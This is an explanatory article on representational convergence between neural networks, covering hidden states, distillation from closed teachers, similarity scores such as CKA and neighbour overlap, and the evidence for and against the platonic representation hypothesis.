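# Representational convergence across models and the cost of aligning a student to a teacher

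## Hidden states, students and closed teachers

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to arrange the same inputs in similar ways. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and inputs with similar meanings usually get lists that are close together. Two networks often place the same inputs near each other even if they started from different random weights, were trained on different data or have different designs. In 2024, four MIT researchers proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that this similarity grows as models become more capable. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes the debate that followed.

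Developers often train one model, the student, on signals from another, the teacher, a practice known as distillation. Companies do not publish the weights or architecture of their strongest models, so these models are closed teachers. Suppose an outsider could still see some of a closed teacher's hidden states. If good models represent things in similar ways, converting the teacher's hidden states into the student's might take little more than one matrix multiplication, and this might remove a good part of the work of imitating the teacher. Judging both possibilities requires knowing what a hidden state is and what it leaves out.

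### From a sentence to a prediction

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the units a language model reads, and each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. "The cat sat on the" might become five tokens. The model looks up each token in a learned table with one row per vocabulary entry. The token's row is its first hidden state, written $h^0$ in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025). The number of coordinates in the row, $d$, is the model's width.

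Each layer then computes something from the current hidden state and adds the result back:

$$h^{i+1} = h^i + F^i(h^i)$$

In the block $F^i$, attention brings in information from earlier tokens (so, strictly, $F^i$ also takes their hidden states as input), and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The plus sign means that each layer adds to the hidden state rather than simply replacing it. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) calls the running sum the residual stream, a view it credits Elhage and colleagues with popularising in 2021. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it, so a late layer can use what an early one added.

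A normalisation step brings the hidden state to a standard size before each part of a block uses it. In the formula given in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (2023), layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates.

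After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state once more and multiplies it by the output head, a matrix with $d$ weights for every vocabulary entry. This gives one score per entry, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. If the model selects "mat", it appends the word to the text and starts again.

A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 produces 33 hidden states per token, counting the first. That is about 676,000 numbers for these five words, but the user sees only the word "mat".

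### Distilling from outputs and from hidden states

A developer can take the training signal from almost any point along this path. The crudest signal is text, which requires no access to the teacher's internals. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to a Reuters review in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

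Probabilities carry more. From the text a student learns that the teacher wrote "mat"; from the probabilities it also learns that "sofa" came close and "carburettor" did not. The usual loss is the KL divergence,

$$\sum_j p^T_j \log \frac{p^T_j}{p^S_j},$$

which is zero only when the student's probabilities $p^S$ equal the teacher's $p^T$. *MTA* (2026) traces the method to Hinton and colleagues in 2015 and still counts it a strong baseline for large language models. In this plain form it requires the two models to have the same vocabulary, an assumption that *OPRD* (2026) makes explicit.

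In hidden-state distillation, the student and teacher process the same text, and the loss penalises the distance between their vectors at chosen layers. Those vectors may have different numbers of coordinates. In *Do We Really Need Multimodal Emotion Language Models Larger Than 1B Parameters?* (2026), the teacher's vectors have 4,096 coordinates and the student's have 1,024, so a projector, a small conversion map, must first bring them into the same space.

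*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) includes a fairly clean test of how much matching hidden states helps, using students of 9, 18 and 24 layers. Students that matched both logits and hidden states beat those that matched logits alone by 2–3% at every size, and both kinds beat ordinary fine-tuning without a teacher by 4–9%, so most of the gain came from matching the logits. The result may not carry over to a closed teacher, because the experimenters built these students by copying layers out of the teacher and keeping its width. The students therefore started out in the teacher's own coordinates, which an outsider's student would not.

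### The same function in different numbers

To see why coordinates matter so much, take a toy hidden state with two of them, $(3, 4)$, and a next layer that computes a single output with the weights $(1, 2)$. The output is $3 \times 1 + 4 \times 2 = 11$. Now change the network in any of these ways:

- Swap the two units and swap their weights. $(4, 3)$ with $(2, 1)$ gives 11.
- Double the hidden state and halve the weights. $(6, 8)$ with $(0.5, 1)$ gives 11.
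- Turn both by ninety degrees. $(-4, 3)$ with $(-2, 1)$ gives 11.

These networks have indistinguishable outputs, but $(3, 4)$ and $(-4, 3)$ are orthogonal, so they have no similarity under a naive comparison.

Let $h$ be a hidden state written as a row, $W$ the weights applied to it, and $Q$ any rotation or reflection, so that $QQ^\top$ is the identity matrix. Then $(hQ)(Q^\top W) = hW$, so rotating the hidden state leaves the result unchanged if the weights are adjusted to match. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, points out that a distillation loss comparing raw coordinates therefore penalizes the student for differences that don't affect what the network computes. Han took hidden states of width 896 from layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and gradually rotated them towards a random orientation. The squared distance between the original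 and rotated vectors rose from 0 to about 700,000 per input, while two scores based on the similarities between inputs did not change. Algebra guaranteed this outcome, since Han was comparing a model with its own rotated copy.

Rotating a real transformer is more constrained than rotating the toy, because all its layers share one residual stream. As *ARO* (2026) explains, the token table, every layer and the output head must all use the same rotation. RMSNorm's division step is compatible with this, since it divides by a quantity proportional to the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. The learned gains act on each coordinate separately, but a gain is multiplication by a diagonal matrix, so we can fold it into the weights that come next. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a language model with suitably rotated weights gives exactly the same outputs as the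 original. Han treats most rotations of a real transformer as only approximately harmless because of the gains, which therefore seems too cautious.

Two training runs start from different random weights, and next-token prediction doesn't require coordinate 17 in one model to represent the same thing as coordinate 17 in the other. Subtracting one model's raw hidden-state vectors from the other's is therefore meaningless, even when they have the same width.

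Hidden states can also differ in ways that are harder to handle than a rotation. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) set out a hierarchy of changes under which researchers might call two sets of hidden states equivalent. Permutations and rotations preserve every distance and angle between inputs, uniform rescaling preserves only the angles, and an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) can distort both. Separately trained models might differ by one of these changes or by something that none of them can undo, and Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models with similar outputs may have quite dissimilar hidden states. Any one network has a great many equivalent versions, but experiments are needed to find out whether a second training run ends up near one of them.

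### What an outsider would and would not see

If an outsider sends text to the closed teacher and gets back one complete vector per token from a single layer, they can find that layer's width by counting the coordinates in a vector. The number of vectors equals the number of tokens, which gives a clue to the tokenizer.

Without the weights, the outsider cannot run the layers that follow, or even the output head that turns the last hidden state into probabilities. The network's depth remains unknown, and the provider may not disclose which layer the vectors come from, or whether they come from before or after the final normalisation. Width is a poor guide to size, because two models of the same width can differ in depth and in the size of their feed-forward networks. Single coordinates mean little, for the reasons just given; the usable information lies in how the vectors for different inputs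 relate to one another. A provider could apply one secret rotation to every vector it handed over without changing those relations, and the rotation would make little difference to someone fitting a linear map.

Ordinary commercial access provides much less than this. It returns text and, in some services, embeddings or the probabilities of a few likely tokens. An embedding is related to the hidden state, but it is normally one vector for a whole passage and typically comes from a separate model made for search, so it gives no token-by-token view of the model that writes the answers. LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote in a commentary that a closed model is "still a black box" to someone distilling it.

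### The dispute of 2026

Distillation from model outputs became a political issue in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory that named the same laboratories, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that billions of tokens had been extracted. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and distillation a common practice.

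"Distillation" has a narrower meaning in this dispute than in research. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026) defined it as prompting a model for outputs that can serve as training data for a different one. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists four methods, all of which use a model's outputs: generating synthetic data, extracting chains of thought, cleaning data and grading another model's answers.

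OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September, describes an effort to obtain "protected reasoning", the record in which a model works through a task before it answers. The operators tried to obtain it by manipulating interactions with the model, without breaking into any database. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, returns to the need to protect exact reasoning traces. OpenAI withholds these traces from users, but the model writes them token by token, so they are not hidden states in the sense used here.

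There seems to be no public case of an outsider training a student on the hidden states of a closed commercial model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, mentions training on a teacher's inner activations only under authorised distillation, which happens within a company or under an open model's licence. It notes that covert distillers often have only the teacher's outputs. The volume of data would also be an obstacle. CNAS cites an estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens for the exchanges that Anthropic counted. Storing one layer's hidden states for 150 billion tokens, at a width of 4,096 and two bytes per number, would take about 1.2 petabytes. So almost all the evidence on closed teachers has to come from open models used as stand-ins.

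### Three questions in one

Asking whether convergence makes a closed teacher cheap to match runs together three things that can come apart.

We can test whether a simple map exists between the two models by fitting one, such as an affine map, from one model's hidden states to the other's and checking that it is accurate on inputs not used to fit it. If the two models arrange inputs similarly, such a map is plausible but not guaranteed.

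Fitting the map requires paired vectors, obtained by running both models on the same inputs. With a closed teacher, each pair requires a query. An unrestricted affine map from 4,096 coordinates to 1,024 has about 4.2 million parameters to fit. If the tokenizers differ, the two models split the text in different places, so pairing their vectors takes some care.

Another question is how much having the map reduces the cost of training a student, which is where most of the money goes. Favorable answers to the other two questions don't settle this one, because a map only converts existing hidden states. The student must still learn to compute useful hidden states from raw text.

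Han took a corrupted language model and trained its hidden states back towards the teacher's until they scored about 0.99 on centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures from 0 to 1 how closely two models agree on how similar inputs are to each other. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still 100 to 10,000 times the teacher's, and the two models almost never agreed on the most likely next token. Training the model to match the teacher's output probabilities instead brought perplexity to within about 1% of the teacher's and agreement to 98%, although the hidden states were no better aligned than before. Part of the failure comes from CKA itself, which ignores rotations, so a network can score almost perfectly with hidden states in coordinates that its own output head cannot use. A fitted map would correct the coordinates, but the student would still have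 to learn the computation that produces the hidden states.

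## How similarity between two models is measured

CKA is one of several scores for comparing two models' hidden states. To compute any of them, researchers run $n$ inputs through both models and put the hidden states in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and one column per coordinate. Matching rows belong to the same input, but the tables can have different numbers of columns. Subtracting each column's mean removes any constant shift, so an affine map between the centred tables is just a matrix. The scores differ mostly in which changes of coordinates they ignore.

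### Scores that allow any linear map

The most direct approach is to fit a map and see how well it predicts. The explained variance of a map from $X$ to $Y$ is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_B \|Y - XB\|_F^2}{\|Y\|_F^2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a table. $R^2$ is 1 when some matrix $B$ reproduces $Y$ exactly and 0 when the best map does no better than guessing the mean. An invertible linear change to $X$ makes no difference, because $B$ can undo it. Rotating $Y$ or rescaling it uniformly makes no difference either, but stretching one coordinate of $Y$ gives errors in that coordinate more weight. The direction of the map matters too. A teacher with 4,096 coordinates might predict a student's 1,024 perfectly while the student recovers only part of the teacher.

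Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two models symmetrically. It consists of finding a weighted sum of $X$'s columns and a weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate as strongly as possible,

$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xa, Yb),$$

then another such pair uncorrelated with those already found, and so on. The usual score is the mean $\frac{1}{p}\sum_i \rho_i$, where $p$ is the smaller of the two widths. The weights $a$ and $b$ can absorb any invertible linear change in either model, so CCA ignores all of them.

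Because canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores every invertible linear change, a faint direction full of noise counts as much as one that carries most of the variation. SVCCA, a variant from 2017, addresses this by first reducing each model's table of vectors to its principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. It keeps enough of them to explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%, and computes the mean correlation on those. Klabunde and colleagues note that SVCCA still ignores rotations, uniform rescaling and shifts, but not every linear change, since stretching a coordinate can alter which directions are kept.

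In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) raised a more basic objection to similarity scores that ignore every linear change. They proved that when models have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, any such score is the same for all models whose vectors are linearly independent. For example, with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 coordinates, all the canonical correlations that the data can determine equal 1 for any two such models. They also argued that scale carries information, because networks trained from different random starts tend to agree on their largest principal components.

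### Scores that allow only a rotation

Their alternative was linear CKA. For each model, take the dot product of every input's vector with every other input's vector. This gives an $n \times n$ table of similarities, $XX^\top$ for one model and $YY^\top$ for the other, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables when we read each as one long vector. The same number follows from the coordinates directly:

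$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

Rotations leave dot products alone and uniform rescaling cancels in the fraction, so CKA ignores both. It does not ignore a general linear map. Kornblith and colleagues rewrote the formula in terms of principal components, which makes the difference from CCA clear. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be unit vectors listing how the inputs score on component $i$ of one model and component $j$ of the other, and let $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ be the variances along those components. Then

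$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \mu_j \langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}.$$

The mean squared canonical correlation contains the same sum without the weights $\lambda_i\mu_j$. In CKA, if each component in one pair has a hundred times the variance of its counterpart in another pair, the first pair gets ten thousand times the weight.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the scores on ten image networks with the same design but different random starts. For each layer of one network, they picked the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was the corresponding one. CKA succeeded 99.3% of the time, $R^2$ 45.4%, and the best version of SVCCA 15.1%. This result did much to make CKA the standard, but it is weaker evidence about maps between layers than it might seem. If neighbouring layers predict each other well, $R^2$ should have trouble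 telling them apart. On transformers, every score did reasonably well.

The Procrustes distance also allows only a rotation or reflection, but here one actually finds the best one:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \|XQ - Y\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|X^\top Y\|_*.$$

The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and one singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$ gives the best $Q$. Scaling both tables to $\|X\|_F = \|Y\|_F = 1$ makes the distance invariant to uniform rescaling as well, and $\|X^\top Y\|_*$ then serves as a similarity score from 0 to 1. If the widths differ, one can add zero coordinates to the narrower model (*How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, 2026). Directions with large variance dominate this score less than they dominate CKA. According to *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*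 (2024), CKA depends on the square of the variance of a disturbed component, whereas a score closely related to the Procrustes score depends on the variance itself.

### Shared neighbours

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap drops coordinates altogether. For each input $i$, find its $k$ nearest neighbours in each model, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and average the share they have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

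When neighbours are found by Euclidean distance, rotating, uniformly rescaling or shifting a model's representations does not change the neighbour overlap. Neither does any other distortion, even a nonlinear one, that leaves each input with the same neighbours. A general linear map can change the neighbours and so can lower the overlap.

The choice of $k$ needs care because the ratio $k/n$ sets the scale of the comparison, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle*. The ten nearest neighbours among a million inputs are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand, so the larger test measures agreement on finer distinctions. Two models can therefore score lower on the larger set without being any less alike.

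### How unrelated models come to look alike

We can't tell whether a similarity score of 0.8 shows strong agreement without knowing what unrelated models would score. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) find that the models' width and depth can each raise scores without any real similarity.

Take two tables of pure noise, each with $n = 1{,}024$ rows and $d = 4{,}096$ columns. Every entry is an independent Gaussian number with variance 1, so the clouds spread equally in all directions and have nothing to do with each other. To estimate their CKA:

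1. The covariance between a column of $X$ and a column of $Y$ is zero on average, but in a finite sample its square averages about $1/n$. There are $d^2$ such pairs of columns, so the squares add up to $d^2/n = 16{,}384$. This is the numerator.
2. Within $X$, each of the $d$ columns has a variance of about 1, and the pairs of different columns contribute another $d^2/n$ or so. The total is $d + d^2/n = 20{,}480$. The same holds for $Y$, so the denominator, the square root of the product of the two totals, is also 20,480.
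3. The common factors cancel, and

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{d^2/n}{d + d^2/n} = \frac{d/n}{1 + d/n} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8.$$

In a space with thousands of dimensions, random vectors are nearly orthogonal, so each input resembles itself and hardly anything else. Both models' $n \times n$ similarity tables then have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. The tables match because every input resembles itself, which is true in any model.

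Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level than CKA on the same noise. Each input has 1,023 possible neighbours, so two unrelated choices of $k = 10$ share on average $10 \times 10/1{,}023 \approx 0.1$ neighbours. Dividing by ten gives a chance overlap of $k/(n-1) \approx 0.01$, which does not depend on the width. CKA would need about 400,000 inputs to reach a chance level of 0.01 at this width.

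Noise that spreads equally in all directions is the extreme case, however. Shi and colleagues give the exact average of CKA over random pairings,

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\mathrm{PR}$, the participation ratio, is a rough count of the directions that carry the variance. If both models had 4,096 coordinates but a participation ratio of 50, the chance level with 1,024 inputs would be about 0.05. The nominal width can thus badly overstate the problem, and comparing a raw score with $d/n$ alone isn't enough to dismiss it.

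CKA is still inflated when the two representations share real signal. Gröger and colleagues prove that for two Gaussian clouds with a fixed true similarity below 1, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the width grows and the number of inputs stays the same. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared image networks with magnetic recordings of brain activity, then shuffled the images so that the two sides no longer matched. Ordinary CKA stayed the same. A debiased version, which removes the contribution of the diagonal, was near zero both before and after the shuffle.

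Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 33 hidden states each per token give 1,089 pairs, and the highest of 1,089 chance scores will be higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues show that this excess grows slowly, at most like $\sqrt{\log M}$ for $M$ pairs. In their simulations, models made of pure noise still had a higher best CKA with 128 layers than with two. Someone who did not know which layer a closed teacher's vectors came from would face a version of this problem when searching the student's layers for the best match.

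### A test with shuffled inputs

Gröger and colleagues' remedy is to measure the chance level on the models at hand. Their permutation test works with any score:

1. Compute the score $s_{\text{obs}}$ with the rows correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that one model's vector for a sentence about cats might sit beside the other's vector for a sentence about tax law. Compute the score again. Each model's internal arrangement is intact, and only the correspondence between the models is gone.
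3. Repeat this $K$ times with fresh shuffles. Their simulations used $K = 200$.
4. Sort the observed score together with the shuffled ones and take the entry at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$ as the threshold $\tau$. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores, counting from the lowest.
5. Rescale the observed score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

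$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

6. Report a p-value as well, $p = (1 + m)/(K+1)$, where $m$ is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the observed one. With 200 shuffles it cannot fall below 1/201, or about 0.005.

If the threshold is 0.80, a raw CKA of 0.85 becomes 0.25, and one of 0.78 becomes 0.

When the reported score is the highest across many layer pairs, each shuffled score it is compared with must also be the highest across those pairs. In each round, the tester applies a single shuffle to all layers of the second model, recomputes the score for every pair and keeps the highest. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum left some of the inflation in the score.

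For CKA, shuffling gave results close to those of the debiased formula. Shuffling also works for scores that have no such formula. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles took about 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an old graphics card. The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable when the models are unrelated. Tokens from one passage probably are not, since they share a topic and a context, and Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that take such groups into account.

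Shi and colleagues argue that calibrating a best-of-many score has a subtler drawback, because the threshold tends to follow whichever layers have the largest participation ratio. If that ratio grows with model size, calibration can reverse a trend in the raw scores. This matters for the platonic representation hypothesis, because calibration removed most of the growth in CKA with model size but left the growth in neighbour overlap.

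### What a score says about the cost of a map

Even a properly calibrated CKA doesn't measure what an outsider with a closed teacher would want to know. High CKA means that the directions with the most variance agree up to a rotation, but it depends very little on the other directions. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the 768-coordinate last layer of BERT, a small language model, starting with the smallest. They measured how many had to be deleted before the damaged copy scored as more different from the original than a second BERT trained from another random start. With CKA, they had to delete 97% of the components, leaving about 23. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier reading sentiment from the hidden states had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. With the Procrustes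 distance, they had to delete about 85%, at which point accuracy was 70%.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) gives a more favourable reading of these measures. It shows that CKA and CCA measure how well the best linear readouts from two models agree, averaged over many possible tasks, where a readout is a linear predictor of some property, such as sentiment. It also shows that the Procrustes distance puts an upper limit on how far apart the readouts can be. A high score therefore indicates that the two models' readouts tend to agree, but the average can hide disagreement on a task that depends on a direction in which the representations vary little. For a language model, the task that matters most is predicting the next token.

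Two models can have low CKA even when a linear map converts one into the other accurately. For example, one model's vectors might have 4,096 coordinates and spread equally in all directions, while the second model's are an exact copy with one coordinate stretched a hundredfold. A linear map converts either set into the other without error, so $R^2$ is 1 both ways. With unlimited data, CKA is only about 0.02, because a single direction dominates the second model. The Procrustes similarity is about 0.55. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports a less extreme simulation, in which removing only the largest component from a set of vectors cut CKA from 1 to 0.27. A linear map from the original vectors still predicts what is left exactly.

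Shared neighbours don't guarantee a linear map either. Shi and colleagues study a distortion that turns each squared distance $D$ into $2(1 - e^{-D/2t})$, for some constant $t$. The new distance grows with the old one, so every input keeps its neighbours and the overlap is perfect. But if three inputs lie on a line at positions 0, 10 and 25, and $t = 1$, all three squared distances become almost exactly 2, so the points form a nearly equilateral triangle. No linear map can produce that triangle, because linear maps send a line to a line or a point.

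$R^2$ is therefore the score closest to the question, provided we compute it on inputs not used for fitting. Otherwise it has the width problem at least as badly as CKA. For unrelated models, $R^2$ on the fitting data is about $d/(n-1)$ until it reaches 1, so with 1,024 paired inputs, a map from a teacher of width 4,096 can fit even random numbers perfectly. Shuffling doesn't help here, because every shuffled pairing also scores 1.

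Like CKA, held-out $R^2$ weights directions by their variance, so a map could explain 95% of the variance and still lose a low-variance direction that the next layer depends on. In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) joined the early layers of one language model to the late layers of another with a different architecture. Because of this weakness, they treated CKA and $R^2$ as auxiliary indicators and relied mainly on whether the combined model worked.

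## The platonic representation hypothesis and the dispute over its evidence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) relies on one of these scores, nearest-neighbour overlap, to argue that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text), "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, a photo of a red ball and the words "a red ball" are two shadows of the same ball. If a vision model and a language model both learn to represent the ball itself, their hidden states should end up alike.

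The hypothesis claims that capable models grow more alike and that they converge on a model of the world. *Reality and Practice* accepts the convergence but disputes the Platonic reading, arguing that the mathematics only compares relations between inputs and does not require an ideal reality behind them. The cost of a map between two models depends heavily on whether, and in what sense, models grow more alike, but not on whether the Platonic reading is correct.

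### The 2024 experiments

Huh and colleagues first ran 1,000 photographs of places through 78 vision models and counted how many of each photo's ten nearest neighbours any two models shared. They also tested every model on 19 classification tasks, counting a task as solved if the model reached 80% of the best score among the 78. The models that solved the most tasks shared the most neighbours with one another, while weak models varied more. Sixty of the 78 were ResNets, an older kind of image network, trained on a range of datasets that included synthetic images. Some of the weak models may therefore have differed from the rest because their training data was unusual.

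The better-known experiment took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models. If two models represent the world similarly, an image's nearest neighbours in the vision model should have captions that are nearest neighbours of its caption in the language model. Huh and colleagues averaged the language model's hidden states over the caption's tokens, compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other, and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models, in a roughly linear relationship.

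But the overlap reached only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 neighbours expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap from full overlap is noise or a sign of major differences.

In its appendix, "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports that CKA, which was tried before neighbour overlap, showed only a very weak trend of alignment, even between models of the same modality. The paper defends the switch by arguing that the precise similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be critical. It also reports no strong signal when the caption's last token was used instead of the average over its tokens. A student has to match its teacher's hidden states token by token, so results on averaged captions may not carry over.

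### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why models' representations might converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. If a best representation exists, larger models are more likely to find it. Larger models can also fit the same data in more ways, but training seems to favour simple solutions, which limits the variety. These arguments are plausible but not quantitative, and they don't imply that models will share the same coordinates. If a network's representation is rotated and the next layer's weights are adjusted to compensate, the network solves exactly the same tasks. The demands of the tasks can therefore make representations alike only up to changes that later layers can undo.

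They also work out an idealised case in which convergence is exact. The world is a sequence of discrete events. Each event has exactly one image and exactly one sentence, and either is enough to identify it. A contrastive learner sees pairs of observations and learns to tell pairs that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The learner's best possible score for a pair is, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often $a$ occurs near $b$ than it does in general:
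$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)}.$$
If umbrellas make up 10% of all observations but 50% of those near rain, the PMI of umbrella and rain is $\log 5 \approx 1.6$.
2. The learner computes its score as a dot product of two hidden states. After ideal training, therefore, $\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \mathrm{PMI}(a,b) + c$.
3. Images of umbrellas appear near images of rain exactly as often as the matching sentences appear near each other, because each event has one of each. The PMI is the same in both modalities.
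4. The vision learner and the language learner therefore have the same table of dot products, apart from the constant.

Subtracting the mean removes the constant, and two sets of vectors with identical dot products can differ only by a rotation or reflection (after padding the narrower set with zeros). A map between them would therefore be easy to fit. But the proof covers contrastive learners, and most language models learn by predicting the next token. The proof also assumes the world is smooth enough for dot products to express the PMI.

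As a check on real data, Huh and colleagues compared two layouts of colours. They derived one by counting which pixel colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and the other from language models' hidden states for 20 colour words. The layouts were roughly the same, and both resembled human colour perception. Colour is a favourable case, though, because it has only three dimensions.

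"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" acknowledges that a one-to-one match between observations and reality is unrealistic. No image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and few captions convey everything in a photo. In the paper's test, the overlap between image and text representations rose as captions became more detailed, which fits the idea that missing information limits alignment. The paper predicts no convergence between narrow systems built for unrelated tasks, and reports that robotics had not shown the same degree of convergence. It also notes that researchers' shared preferences and hardware could be making models alike for reasons unrelated to reality.

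### Calibrated scores and the Aristotelian version

Gröger and colleagues repeated the image–caption comparison with 204 pairs of models, drawn from 12 language models and 17 vision models. They measured how well each score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibrating the score against shuffled pairings as the previous section describes. Calibration reduced the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for the Procrustes distance, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

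Gröger and colleagues then used a version of CKA that responds only to inputs that are very close together, and it showed no alignment after calibration. The models' representations increasingly matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge only to shared local neighbourhoods. They present this as a refinement of the platonic hypothesis, since full convergence would also imply shared neighbourhoods. A correlation of 0.45 is still not negligible. They also say that they report whether there is calibrated evidence for convergence, without proving or disproving it.

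Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of why networks might agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. In their model, every input has a short list of attributes, such as "cat" or "outdoors", and each network has its own vector for every attribute. An input's hidden state is a weighted sum of its attributes' vectors, plus some noise, and each network weights the attributes differently. Two inputs that share many attributes are close in any such network, but the exact distance between them depends on the network's weights.

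Some evidence supports this. Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a small number of active features. These features often aligned better between vision and language models than the hidden states did. Language models and text embedding models also aligned better on common words than on rare ones, as expected if they had learned rare words with more noise.

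Bangachev and colleagues also doubt that chance explains why wider models have higher CKA. Wider networks have more room to keep attribute vectors apart, which could make them really more alike. But calibrating by shuffling the inputs would leave most of a real gain in similarity intact, so such a gain can't by itself explain why calibration removed so much of the trend.

### Fifteen million images

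An item's ten nearest neighbours in a pool of 1,024 may not be very similar to it. If a small collection contains only two cars, both models will pick one as a neighbour of the other. In a collection of millions, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the original 1,024 queries and enlarging the pool of possible neighbours. They used DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, and OpenLLaMA 3B, a small open language model.

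The two models shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours when there were 1,024 candidates, but only 0.8% when there were 15 million. The overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 5.8% to 0.1%. These figures are still far above chance, but Koepke and colleagues point out that models with the same representation would agree at every level of detail.

The overlap held steady as the pool grew when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the pool's size. The original experiment used about the same proportion, ten out of 1,024. In a pool of a million images, stronger language models no longer had clearly higher overlap with DINOv2 at ten neighbours, but they did at 1% of the pool. The agreement that grows with capability seems to be about broad categories.

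Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the 2024 trend, using 55 models in all. The newer models did not follow the trend on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, where the old trend line predicted their overlap worse than guessing their average would have. The trend partly continued on HellaSwag and Wikitext, which are closer to plain text prediction.

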